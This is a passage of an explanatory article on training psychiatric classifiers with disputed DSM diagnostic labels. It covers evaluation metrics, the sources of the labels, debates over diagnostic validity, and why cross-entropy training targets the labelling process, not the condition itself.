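# Training classifiers on psychiatric categories whose validity is disputed

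## What is a diagnostic label, and what does a classifier do with it?

A psychiatric classifier is a computer program that takes data about a person, such as a brain scan, a recording of speech or a health record, and returns a diagnosis. Researchers build these programs by machine learning. They collect data from many people who already have the diagnosis and many who don't, and a training program fits a rule to those examples, so the researchers don't have to write the rule themselves. Each example has a label, which records whether the person has the diagnosis.

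Many diagnostic labels in medicine rest on a measurement. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, partly from a blood test called hemoglobin A1C. A psychiatric label nearly always rests on what a patient reports and what a clinician observes, and psychiatrists and philosophers still dispute whether the categories mark real and distinct conditions ("Are the diagnoses real?", in the words of a July 2026 commentary in Psychiatric Times). A classifier can therefore become very good at reproducing a diagnosis while it remains unclear what it is detecting.

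### How clinicians arrive at a diagnosis

Many of these diagnoses follow the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's list of disorders and their criteria. Clinicians now use the DSM-5-TR, a 2022 revision of the 2013 edition. Its criteria for major depression include a list of symptoms, the minimum number a patient must have, a minimum duration and a few further conditions. According to UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), which reprints these criteria, the association did not change them between the two versions.

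The list has nine items:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a marked change in weight or appetite
4. insomnia or sleeping too much
5. agitation or slowing that other people can see
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
8. trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

A person must have at least five of these symptoms within the same two weeks, and they must be a change from how the person was before. At least one of the five has to be depressed mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause "clinically significant distress or impairment" at work, socially or in some other important part of life. The diagnosis does not apply if a drug or another medical condition produced the symptoms, if a psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia explains them better, or if the person has ever had a manic episode (a period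 of abnormally high mood and energy) or a milder, hypomanic episode.

Nine items allow 256 combinations of five or more, but 29 of these fail that rule because they include neither depressed mood nor loss of interest. That leaves 227 ways to meet the symptom count. Any two people who qualify must have at least one item in common, since each has at least five of the nine. But several items cover opposite symptoms. One patient might have low mood, insomnia, weight loss, agitation and fatigue. Another might have lost interest in everything and sleep twelve hours a night, with guilt, poor concentration and thoughts of death. They overlap only on the sleep item, and their sleep problems are opposite. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) therefore notes that two patients with this diagnosis may not share a single symptom.

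Applying the rule still requires a good deal of clinical judgement. It sets no numerical threshold for "clinically significant" distress. When someone has just lost a spouse or a livelihood, the DSM text leaves the clinician to judge whether the person has a depressive episode in addition to a normal response to the loss. Itani and Rossignol (2020), in *At the Crossroads Between Psychiatry and Machine Learning*, describe DSM criteria in general as open to subjective interpretation, and they note that the labels in machine-learning research come from these same assessments.

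No laboratory test can settle a doubtful case of depression. StatPearls' *Major Depressive Disorder* (2023) explains that when a patient seems depressed, doctors order blood work to rule out other causes, such as a thyroid problem. A former member of the committee planning the next DSM wrote in Nautilus' *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026) that no psychiatric condition has a scientifically valid biomarker (a biological sign that a laboratory can measure), except for the proteins that help to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes the committee's planned process for adding biological findings to the manual as they mature. For now, a person has major depression, in the DSM's sense, if a clinician judges that they meet the criteria.

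### How a classifier learns from labels

The usual method is supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its answer. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues, 2016) explains the method using autism, another diagnosis that clinicians make from behaviour.

The researchers took brain scans of 154 males from a public archive, 77 with an autism diagnosis and 77 without. The scans recorded changes in blood oxygen across the brain while each person lay at rest. The researchers divided the brain into 200 regions and calculated how closely the signals from each pair of regions rose and fell together. Two hundred regions make 19,900 pairs, so the input for each person was a row of 19,900 numbers, followed by a label of either "autism" or "no autism".

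A simple classifier gives each number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and returns "autism" if the total passes a threshold. During training, the program adjusts the weights until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. With 19,900 numbers and 154 people, a close match is easy to get. Some combination of numbers will separate the two groups by coincidence, much as a long enough questionnaire would turn up some set of answers that happened to divide any two groups of strangers. This is called overfitting, and it makes a classifier's score on its own training examples nearly useless.

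Researchers hold some people back from training, then have the classifier predict their labels and count how often the prediction matches. To avoid wasting data, they usually split the sample into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served once as the test. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues found that standard classifiers tested this way matched the labels of about 60 to 70% of people, where guessing would match 50%.

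A held-out test guards against coincidence, but not against every source of error. If the autism group had lower IQs on average, a classifier could sort people by IQ and score well on the held-out people too, so the researchers matched their groups on IQ, age and head movement. The test also doesn't protect against a problem that runs through all the labels, because the test and training labels come from the same source.

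### Balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that match the label. It is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a depression label, and a classifier sorts all 1,000 as follows:

| | Label: depression | Label: no depression |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: depression | 70 | 90 |
| Classifier: no depression | 30 | 810 |
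| Total | 100 | 900 |

The classifier matches the label for 70 + 810 = 880 patients, an accuracy of 88%. But a program that returned "no depression" for every patient would be 90% accurate.

Balanced accuracy removes this reward for ignoring the smaller group by scoring each column separately and averaging the two scores. The classifier correctly identifies 70 of the 100 patients with the label, a sensitivity of 70%, and 810 of the 900 without it, a specificity of 90%, so its balanced accuracy is 80%. The program that always returns "no depression" has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

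Each half of the calculation uses only its own column, so balanced accuracy does not depend on how common the label is. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the measure partly for that reason. The share of flagged patients who carry the label does depend on how common it is. Here the classifier flags 160 patients, of whom 70, or 44%, carry the label. In a clinic where half the patients carry it, that share would rise to 88% with the same sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy.

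### Kappa

Balanced accuracy is calculated by treating one set of answers as correct. Kappa measures agreement between two sets of answers without assuming that either is correct, and psychiatrists use it to check whether clinicians agree with each other. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* reports that the first table in psychologist Jacob Cohen's paper introducing kappa showed two clinical psychologists classifying people as schizophrenic, neurotic or brain-damaged.

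Suppose two clinicians each assess the same 100 patients.

| | Clinician B: depression | Clinician B: no depression |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: depression | 40 | 10 |
| Clinician A: no depression | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 patients out of 100. But each of them diagnoses depression in half the patients, and two people tossing coins would agree half the time as well. Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

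kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Unlike balanced accuracy, kappa depends on how common the diagnosis is. Suppose the diagnosis is rarer, and both clinicians diagnose depression in 5 of 100 patients, each diagnoses it in 10 whom the other does not, and both rule it out in 75. They still agree on 80 patients. But each now diagnoses only 15, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of patients, and kappa falls to 0.22. A kappa from a specialist clinic therefore isn't directly comparable with one from the general population.

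When the two groups are the same size, kappa equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 (*Metrics reloaded*, 2022). If we treat B's diagnoses in the first table of clinicians as the correct answers, without changing any of the counts, A's balanced accuracy is 80%. The formula then gives 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60, the same kappa as before.

### Where a "depression" label comes from

In practice four different things play the part of clinician B, and they don't always pick out the same people.

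The most careful way to assign a diagnostic label is the structured interview, in which a trained interviewer works through fixed questions and scoring rules that follow the DSM criteria. A semi-structured version allows follow-up questions. Shani and Stade treat interviews of this kind as the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive, and few research groups can interview as many people as machine learning requires.

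Health records already contain diagnostic labels. After a visit, a clinician enters a diagnosis code, usually from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The DSM-5-TR includes ICD-10 codes for billing (Psychiatric Times, 2026), so a DSM diagnosis can easily be recorded as an ICD code. The code shows the clinician's conclusion but not the symptoms behind it.

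Questionnaires produce a label by adding up scores. The most familiar is the PHQ-9, which has nine questions, one for each DSM symptom of depression. Patients score each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and researchers commonly count a total of 10 or more, out of 27, as depression. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* summarizes a pooled analysis of 42 studies, by Negeri and colleagues, in which this cut-off gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity (85% each) against semi-structured interviews. The cut-off is looser than the DSM's rule, which requires low mood or loss of interest. Somebody who scores 2 on each of sleep, appetite, fatigue, concentration and restlessness reaches 10 without either symptom.

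Some studies label people by what they say about themselves, such as a post reading "I have depression", or by their membership of a depression forum. These labels are cheap to collect, and the researchers may not need to contact anyone. Shani and Stade criticize the practice because such signals have matched outside evidence poorly.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability, which kappa measures, is how far repeated or independent assessments of the same person give the same diagnosis. Validity is harder to define. People use the word to mean either that a diagnosis corresponds to something real and distinct, or that it supports the predictions one would expect of it, such as how the illness will develop or which treatment will help.

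A category can have perfect reliability and no validity in either sense. If a manual defined "odd-date disorder" as having a birthday on an odd-numbered day of the month, two clinicians with access to birth certificates would agree on every patient, for a kappa of 1. Yet the disorder would have no cause, typical course or treatment, and a doctor could not use the diagnosis to infer anything else about the patient.

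A diagnosis can't be valid without being reliable. If two clinicians agreed on depression no more often than chance, their diagnoses could hardly track anything about the patients. Shani and Stade state the general rule that reliability sets the upper limit of validity. Better interviews and better training raise that limit, which is a good reason to prefer them. But when Shani and Stade call an interview valid, they mean that it captures the construct it is meant to capture. Even if an interview captured the DSM's concept of depression perfectly, that concept might correspond to one condition, several, or part of a continuum.

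A classifier trained on odd-date disorder, with dates of birth among its inputs, would reach a balanced accuracy of 100% on held-out patients at any hospital, and no step in the testing procedure would show that anything was wrong.

In their work on programs that grade the output of language models, Collot and colleagues set kappa aside because they want to measure accuracy against a known truth, not consistency with another source of labels. Researchers who study depression have no known truth to measure against. A balanced accuracy of 80% in their studies measures agreement with an interviewer, a billing code, a questionnaire total or a forum post, so its meaning is limited by what that label means.

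## Why is the validity of psychiatric categories disputed?

From the nineteenth century on, doctors in much of medicine checked their diagnoses against autopsy findings, which could settle disputes. In *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*, published in Psychiatric Times, Ghaemi and Ruffalo, who both teach psychiatry, credit this practice with making medicine scientific. Psychiatrists of the period tried it too, but they found no abnormalities to match the syndromes (sets of symptoms that tend to occur together) they saw in their patients, so they needed other evidence that a diagnosis was real.

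### What would make a diagnosis valid?

The most influential proposal came from Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*. They wanted researchers to gather five kinds of evidence:

1. a clinical description, covering the symptoms and also who gets the condition and what tends to set it off
2. laboratory studies, including psychological tests and post-mortem findings
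3. criteria that exclude people with other disorders
4. follow-up studies, to see whether patients keep the same diagnosis and how they fare
5. family studies, to see whether the condition is more common among patients' relatives

Robins and Guze drew on follow-up and family studies of schizophrenia that separated patients with a poor prognosis from those with a good one. They concluded that patients with a good prognosis had a different illness, not mild schizophrenia. The DSM-III (1980) relied on this result when it listed schizophrenia and schizophreniform disorder as separate diagnoses.

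For most diagnoses they had little evidence of this sort. Robert Spitzer, the manual's main architect, argued that clinicians had to agree on who had a disorder before anyone could test its validity. Ghaemi and Ruffalo think that the profession mostly did not go on to test validity after reaching agreement. They say that schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and borderline personality disorder do reasonably well on the 1970 tests, but that many other diagnoses do not. They do not list major depression among those that do well.

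*Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Kendell and Jablensky, 2003) argues that the tests themselves are flawed. Robins and Guze took a raised rate of the same disorder among relatives as a strong sign of a valid entity, but traits that vary continuously, such as height, also run in families without marking a distinct condition. When Robins and Guze couldn't predict every patient's outcome, they inferred that their criteria needed refinement, but refinement can't remove the errors if no boundary exists between patients with good and poor prognoses.

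Kendell and Jablensky proposed a stricter standard, under which a diagnosis based on symptoms is valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from neighbouring disorders and from health. If depression were a distinct condition, a chart that placed everyone in a population according to their symptoms would show a cluster of people who have it, a much larger cluster of people who don't, and few people between them. A diagnosis can also be valid if it rests on something more basic than symptoms and differs in kind at that level, as Down's syndrome does with its extra chromosome. Intermediate cases don't make a diagnosis invalid as long as they are rare. Down's syndrome is still a valid diagnosis even though some people have the extra chromosome in only some of their cells. Doctors also don't have to know the cause for a diagnosis to be valid. They could recognize children with Down's syndrome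 well before researchers discovered the extra chromosome in 1959.

By this standard, Kendell and Jablensky could not yet call most psychiatric diagnoses valid, including schizophrenia, but they thought many were invaluable to clinicians. A diagnosis has utility, in their sense, if it gives nontrivial information about prognosis and treatment, or leads to testable claims about biological and social factors. Utility comes in degrees and depends on who is using the diagnosis, whereas validity in their sense is all or nothing and doesn't change with the setting. For example, bipolar disorder is a useful diagnosis on an acute ward, where staff have to work out who needs long-term medication. In a rehabilitation programme, it may be less useful to staff than knowing who takes their pills and who upsets the other residents.

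Psychiatrists often treated validity and utility as the same thing, and Kendell had done so himself. In 2002 he wrote that claims about diagnostic validity are "essentially statements about predictive power and hence practical utility" (quoted in Zautra, *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis*). Some of the dispute over whether diagnoses are valid arises because people use "valid" in these two senses.

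### Different symptoms, and more than one diagnosis

Of the 227 combinations that meet the symptom count for depression, 105 contain exactly five symptoms, 77 contain six, 35 contain seven, nine contain eight and one contains all nine. A patient with any of the 105 five-symptom combinations would stop qualifying if one symptom cleared up.

Variety in symptoms alone is weak evidence against a category. The same infection can give one person a fever and another a cough. Conversely, Kendell and Jablensky point out that tuberculosis and lung cancer can look almost identical, yet nobody doubts that they are different diseases, because one involves a bacterium and the tissue looks different under a microscope. Clinicians have no such evidence for depression.

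The symptoms are also less well defined than they seem. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (Montero-Espinoza, 2025) examines anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure. Researchers measure it with several questionnaires, and the same person could have anhedonia according to one but not another. One set, the Chapman scales, was designed to leave out the kind of anhedonia that goes with depression. Researchers who use symptoms instead of diagnoses will still have this problem.

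Many patients also qualify for several diagnoses at once, which psychiatrists call comorbidity. Van Loo and Romeijn (2015) report in *Psychiatric comorbidity* that as many as 45% of patients meet the criteria for more than one disorder within a year. Some comorbidity results from how committees write the criteria. Poor sleep, fatigue and trouble concentrating count towards both major depression and generalized anxiety disorder, so a patient with all three already has several of the symptoms needed for each diagnosis.

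Van Loo and Romeijn found that shared criteria can't fully explain why disorders occur together. From a survey of 7,072 Dutch adults, they chose four symptoms that people had experienced for weeks at some time in their lives. They then invented two disorders with no symptom in common, one requiring depressed mood and insomnia, the other anxiety and poor concentration. The first disorder applied to 1,923 people, the second to 1,675, and both to 1,084. If the two were unrelated, about 455 people would be expected to have both (1,923 × 1,675 / 7,072).

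Van Loo and Romeijn then loosened the second definition so that insomnia could count in place of poor concentration. The overlap grew, although nobody's symptoms had changed. They conclude that comorbidity depends both on how people's symptoms occur together and on how someone chose to define the disorders. Because people reported symptoms from their whole lives, some of the 1,084 may have had them years apart.

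### Looking for the gaps

The same survey shows roughly what the lack of a zone of rarity looks like. Of the 7,072 people, 2,390 had never had any of the four symptoms and 1,084 had had all four. The remaining 3,598, about half the sample, had had some but not all of them.

Four symptoms are too few to settle the matter, but Kendell and Jablensky reviewed more careful searches for gaps between related syndromes and between depression and normality, and most of those had failed too. They also noted that small changes in the definition of depression could produce large changes in how many people had it, which would be odd if almost no one fell near the cutoff. In Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab recalls Spitzer's explanation for requiring five symptoms: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much."

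However, at least one statistical analysis had separated schizophrenia from other syndromes, and others had found clusters that matched mania, depression and acute schizophrenia. Kendell and Jablensky concluded that nobody had shown that boundaries between syndromes were absent, because researchers had rarely run the right kind of study.

### Shared genetic risk

Genetic studies offer evidence that doesn't come from symptom lists, although researchers still need diagnoses to decide who counts as a case. In 2025 Grotzinger and colleagues published a comparison of 14 disorders with 1,056,201 cases, which The Mental Elf's *Shared genetic patterns found across 14 psychiatric disorders* summarizes. They looked for common genetic variants that affect the risk of more than one disorder, then used a statistical model to group the disorders that share the most risk. The model had five groups, or factors:

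| Factor | Disorders |
|---|---|
| Compulsive | anorexia nervosa, OCD, Tourette's syndrome, anxiety disorders |
| Schizophrenia and bipolar | schizophrenia, bipolar disorder |
| Neurodevelopmental | autism, ADHD, Tourette's syndrome |
| Internalizing | major depression, PTSD, anxiety disorders |
| Substance use | alcohol, cannabis and opioid use disorders, nicotine dependence, ADHD |

Three of the diagnoses appear under two factors. The factors also correlated moderately with each other, so there may be a general genetic risk for mental disorder as well as the more specific ones. *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders* reports that the five-factor model still fitted well with newer data on bipolar disorder, depression and PTSD.

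Geneticists measure the overlap between two disorders as a genetic correlation, where 0 means that the genetic influences on them are unrelated and 1 means that they coincide. *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* gives a correlation of 0.68 between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and an average of 0.28 over all 55 pairs of 11 diagnoses. Earlier work found that neurological diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's were genetically distinct. A sharp genetic line between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is therefore hard to defend, but the typical pair is much more distinct, since a correlation of 0.28 leaves most of the genetic influence unshared.

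Some of the genetic overlap could come from misdiagnosis. If doctors diagnose schizophrenia in some people who have bipolar disorder, the two groups will look genetically alike even if the illnesses are separate. Grotzinger and colleagues repeated their analysis without the cases who had reported their own diagnosis, and the five factors still fitted the data. This check addresses errors in self-reported diagnoses but not clinicians' mistakes. They ran the full set of analyses only on people of European ancestry because the other samples were too small.

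### RDoC

In 2013, shortly before the DSM-5 came out, Thomas Insel, director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), said the agency would look elsewhere for its research categories. The Scientist's *NIMH to Steer Away from New Manual* quoted him as writing that the DSM was "at best, a dictionary". Instead, the agency planned to use the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which Insel said would transform diagnosis.

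Researchers using RDoC start with a function that everyone has, such as attention or the response to threat, instead of a diagnosis. They study how that function varies from healthy people to severely ill ones. RDoC groups these functions into six domains, and researchers are supposed to measure each function in several ways, for example through brain circuits, behaviour and people's own reports.

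*Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022), written by RDoC's leaders, gives an example of why this might help. In a study of people with psychosis, 28% of those diagnosed with schizophrenia did not differ significantly from healthy people on cognitive tests, although the disorder has a reputation for severe cognitive impairment. Among those with psychotic bipolar disorder, 46% had moderate or severe impairment. A researcher studying impaired cognition would do better to measure it than to recruit by diagnosis.

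A critic quoted by Morris and colleagues objected that RDoC's interest in brain circuits common to many species would lead researchers to neglect what is unique to humans: "One cannot study in rats the belief that one is worthless". Morris and colleagues reply that RDoC does not limit researchers to functions that humans share with other animals. Montero-Espinoza doubts that RDoC is independent of the DSM, since its researchers still use symptom scales that psychologists developed for particular diagnoses.

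Dukart, Lotter and colleagues (2026) raise a more biological objection in *The many-to-many problem of endophenotypes in psychiatry*. Different chemical disturbances can occur in the same brain regions and circuits. This is a problem for RDoC researchers, who assume that they can trace a disturbed function to a particular region or circuit. For example, the brain-wide maps of one receptor for the neurotransmitter GABA and one for serotonin share about 80% of their variance. Two patients could therefore have nearly identical scans and need different drugs.

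NIMH's practice changed less drastically than Insel's announcement suggested. Morris and colleagues write that the agency never stopped funding research on existing diagnoses, and that these remain the standard for clinical use. NIMH also issued seventeen funding calls for RDoC, which led to more than a thousand papers. The newsletter article *RDoC more than a decade later* describes the framework as experimental and its prospects as uncertain. In mid-2026, NIMH's *RDoC Funding Opportunities* listed no open calls, though the agency still invited researchers to submit their own RDoC projects.

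### HiTOP

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) keeps symptoms but replaces the categories. Its developers use a statistical method, factor analysis. Suppose several thousand people rate how often they feel hopeless, panic in crowds, drink heavily and so on. Some of these ratings rise and fall together. Factor analysis finds a smaller set of scores that would account for those correlations, just as a single "verbal ability" score might explain why good readers also tend to be good spellers. The new scores correlate with each other too, so the researchers can group them into broader ones.

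The result is a hierarchy with narrow symptoms and traits at the bottom, groupings such as distress and fear above them, then broad spectra such as internalizing, and a general factor for mental disorder as a whole at the top. A patient gets a score on each dimension instead of a yes or no for each disorder. Depression and generalized anxiety, which are separate diagnoses in the DSM, both fall largely under internalizing.

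Ghaemi and Ruffalo regard HiTOP as a step backwards. They think its developers concentrate on symptoms at one point in time and neglect how an illness unfolds, whether it runs in families and what treatment helps. They want psychiatrists to ask the kind of question a cardiologist asks about chest pain, such as whether it comes on with exertion and how long it lasts. Their criticism about course has merit, but the genetic evidence is more favourable to HiTOP. In a genetic study by Grotzinger and colleagues, which did not analyse symptom ratings, depression and anxiety disorders also fell into one internalizing factor.

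Symptoms can also correlate without any underlying dimension. Researchers who favour the network approach suggest that symptoms cause each other, as when insomnia makes a person tired, tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, and falling behind at work lowers their mood. Factor analysis of these symptoms would still return a factor. Dukart and colleagues add that even a well-measured symptom can have different biological causes in different people, and a score on a dimension won't separate those people any better than a diagnosis does.

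It's hard to say which framework is best supported, because their supporters use different tests. Zautra explains that DSM committees give most weight to evidence such as the course of an illness and its response to treatment. HiTOP researchers first check how well their dimensions account for the correlations among symptoms, while RDoC researchers look for causes and mechanisms. A framework could pass its own test and fail the other two. Zautra sees no prospect of a common standard of validity, so he suggests developing common standards of usefulness.

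### The case for keeping the diagnoses

Pies and Ruffalo defend diagnosis in *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times), but they concede at the start that many DSM diagnoses, including major depression, have low kappas and that most have no specific biological marker. They also cite the DSM-5's statement that the evidence "places many, if not most, disorders on a spectrum".

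Defenders of psychiatric categories argue that a diagnosis helps predict how a patient will fare. In one international study, a diagnosis of schizophrenia predicted well how patients were doing 13 years later. Bipolar disorder that starts early tends to persist through adolescence into adulthood. Pies adds that over 25 years he saw many patients who were relieved to learn that they had bipolar disorder, because it explained years of severe mood swings, and that many of them did much better on lithium.

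Other specialties also diagnose some conditions without laboratory tests. Neurologists diagnose migraine from what patients tell them, and Pies and Ruffalo observe that nobody accuses neurologists of merely labelling people. Even conditions that can be measured exactly may have no natural boundary. Kendell and Jablensky point out that high blood pressure and diabetes shade into normality much as depression does, so doctors have to choose a cutoff.

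The comparison with blood pressure is a good answer to the claim that a real illness must have sharp edges, but it supports the DSM less than it might seem to. Doctors choose blood pressure thresholds to manage the risk of heart disease, whereas Aftab can't see that the DSM's thresholds clearly optimize anything. A blood pressure monitor also gives the same reading wherever a committee puts the threshold. Van Loo and Romeijn note that the DSM criteria, by contrast, both define a disorder and are used to measure it, which leaves no independent reading to check.

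Psychiatrists can also be misled by a category's usefulness. Ghaemi and Ruffalo point out that for much of the twentieth century, psychiatrists found it useful to treat homosexuality as a mental illness. Ruffalo's two articles are still compatible, because both argue mainly from a few severe disorders, such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and OCD. The argument is fairly strong for those disorders, but it doesn't extend to all of the few hundred in the manual.

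### The plan for the next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association's roadmap of January 2026, a set of five papers by the committee planning the next edition of the DSM and its subcommittees, suggests renaming the manual the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual* and keeping a fuller record for each patient. Besides diagnoses, the record would cover the person's circumstances and functioning, any relevant biological findings, and features such as anxiety that occur in many disorders. A clinician who knew little about a patient could choose a broad diagnosis such as psychosis, and a specific one when more information was available.

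According to Aftab, the committee accepts that its categories are not natural kinds, groupings that exist in nature whatever people decide. According to one of the papers, "only a minority of patients present with a classic form of one disorder". The committee would keep the categories anyway, since clinicians must choose from a limited set of options. In one worked example, a patient is diagnosed with prolonged grief disorder, PTSD and alcohol use disorder. The proposed record would add the patient's low income, childhood abuse, irritable bowel syndrome, overreactive amygdala (a brain region involved in fear) and general anxiety.

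Aftab welcomes much of this but calls the absence of a section on psychological factors, such as personality and attachment patterns, an "inexcusable oversight". He wants the manual to explain where its thresholds came from and to show how well researchers have validated each diagnosis, because readers could currently assume that all the diagnoses are equally well supported. He also finds the committee's idea of a dimension inadequate. Adding up symptoms gives a continuous score, but it doesn't show that the symptoms belong together or that the score measures something different from related scores. HiTOP's developers test for both, and he would put HiTOP in the appendix.

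In Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the 'bible' of psychiatry, unveiled* (2026), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María warns that too much emphasis on biological markers could medicalize distress in a new way. In the same article, the psychiatrist Francisco Collazos says the plan is still under discussion, and at a briefing that month specialists could not give journalists a date for the next edition. The committee would like to update the manual continuously online. Researchers who pool health records would then have to check which version of the criteria applied when each patient was diagnosed.

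### Four views of what a category could be

A psychiatric category could be a distinct disease, with its own cause or at least few cases that fall between it and other conditions. Doctors have found such diseases among psychiatric patients. Dukart and colleagues mention Wilson's disease and anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, which moved from psychiatry to neurology once doctors had reliable tests. The conditions that are most clearly distinct diseases therefore tend to leave psychiatry. Of the diagnoses that remain, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are among the best supported, but their genetic overlap makes it unlikely that each is a wholly separate disease.

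If a category is a cut-off on a continuum, everybody has the underlying trait to some degree, and the diagnosis marks the point where clinicians have decided to call it a disorder. A person just below the cut-off then has more in common with someone just above it than either has with a severely ill patient. The failed searches for a gap between depression and normality fit this view. Whether the cut-off is in a good place depends on what it is for.

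A diagnosis might instead cover a mixture of conditions that look alike. Dropsy, an old diagnosis for swelling, went out of use when doctors learned that it had several causes. Depression may also turn out to be several conditions. Aftab reports that about 27% of patients have raised levels of a blood marker of inflammation, and that these patients respond better to certain other antidepressants than to the most commonly prescribed type. But researchers who have tried to divide depression into subtypes have arrived at anywhere from 2 to 16. Dukart and colleagues suspect that there may be no separate subtypes, because one patient can have several disturbed biological pathways at once, in any combination.

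Van Loo and Romeijn favour the view that a category is a practical convention. Anyone who repeats their count of Dutch adults with two disorders will get the same number, 1,084, but that number exists only because somebody first chose how to define each disorder. Pies and Ruffalo use the philosopher and psychologist Peter Zachar's term "practical kinds" for a similar idea. A person alone on a desert island with hallucinations and paranoid delusions would suffer just as much without a name for the condition. The convention is psychiatrists' choice of which patterns to group together and where to set the limits of each category.

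Different views may be right for different diagnoses, and Kendell and Jablensky see no conflict in principle between distinct diseases and continuous variation. Depression could easily turn out to be a broad continuum that includes a few separate illnesses, with the threshold for diagnosis set at five symptoms because four seemed too few.

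## What does training on diagnoses optimize?

Training works the same way whichever of these views is right. It adjusts the classifier to minimize a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the classifier's answers fit the labels. The choice of loss and labels therefore determines what the classifier estimates.

### The best possible prediction

Many classifiers return a probability, such as a 70% chance of depression, and somebody later picks a threshold for turning it into a yes or no. The usual loss for training them is cross-entropy. For one person it is

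loss = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

where p is the classifier's probability, and y is 1 if the person has the label and 0 if not. If someone has the label and the classifier gave 90%, the loss is −log(0.9), or 0.11. If it gave 10%, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Suppose 100 people have exactly the same inputs, and 70 of them have the label. The classifier gives all of them the same p, so its average loss is −0.7 × log(p) − 0.3 × log(1 − p). This is 0.69 if p is 50% and 0.76 if p is 90%. The minimum is 0.61, at exactly 70%.

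The same is true for any other share. If q is the share of people with these inputs who have the label, the slope of the average loss is (p − q) / (p × (1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest when p equals q. The best possible classifier therefore returns P(label given inputs).

*Dynamics to decision* (2026) gets the same result by splitting the average loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the labels, the uncertainty that remains however good the classifier is (0.61 in the example). The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q and is zero only when they are equal. If a classifier predicted 90% in the example, this second part would be 0.15. Squared error, another common loss, has its minimum at the same place, so switching to it wouldn't change the target.

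This result assumes unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to fit any pattern. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) notes that when only certain forms of classifier are allowed, even the one with the lowest loss may be badly calibrated. (If a classifier is calibrated, about 40% of the people it gives a probability of 40% have the label.) Researchers often correct this afterwards by adjusting the probabilities to fit the labels of people left out of training. But this only brings the classifier closer to P(label given inputs), because the adjustment uses the same kind of label.

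P(label given inputs) is the probability that this labelling process would record the diagnosis for somebody with these inputs. It can differ greatly from the probability that the person has the condition. Suppose that 60% of people with certain inputs have the condition, and that clinicians diagnose half of them and a tenth of the rest. Then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34% of the group get the label. The best possible classifier trained on these labels would return 34%, and more data from the same clinicians would only bring a weaker classifier closer to that figure.

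### Two clinics

The target can also move when nobody has made an identifiable mistake. Imagine two clinics that each see 100 patients with mild symptoms, 100 with moderate symptoms and 100 with severe ones. The patients at one clinic give the same answers as the patients at the other. The clinicians differ only in how much trouble at work or at home they want to see before they call it "clinically significant". They diagnose depression in these shares of their patients:

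| Symptoms | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Moderate | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Severe | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |

If the classifier's only input is the severity of the symptoms, each column is also the optimal classifier for the labels it came from. With a threshold of 50%, clinic A's classifier returns "depression" for moderate and severe patients, and clinic B's only for severe patients. A's classifier matches 82% of the labels at clinic A and 72% at clinic B. B's matches 85% at clinic B and 68% at clinic A. Neither overfitting nor a difference between the clinics' patients explains these drops, though a researcher who saw them might conclude that one of them did.

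Pooling the data gives 50% for moderate patients, which matches neither clinic's habits and doesn't show which clinic is right. The best achievable accuracy over all 600 patients is then 77%. If the inputs also reveal the clinic, say through the layout of a form, the training program can fit each clinic's column separately and accuracy rises to 83%, even though the classifier has no new information about anyone's symptoms.

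*A multisite study of the clinical diagnosis of different autism spectrum disorders* (2012) compared 12 university centres where specialists assessed children for a genetic study. The children's scores on standard measures were similar across centres, but the centres differed in how they assigned the autism diagnoses used at the time.

### The source of the label

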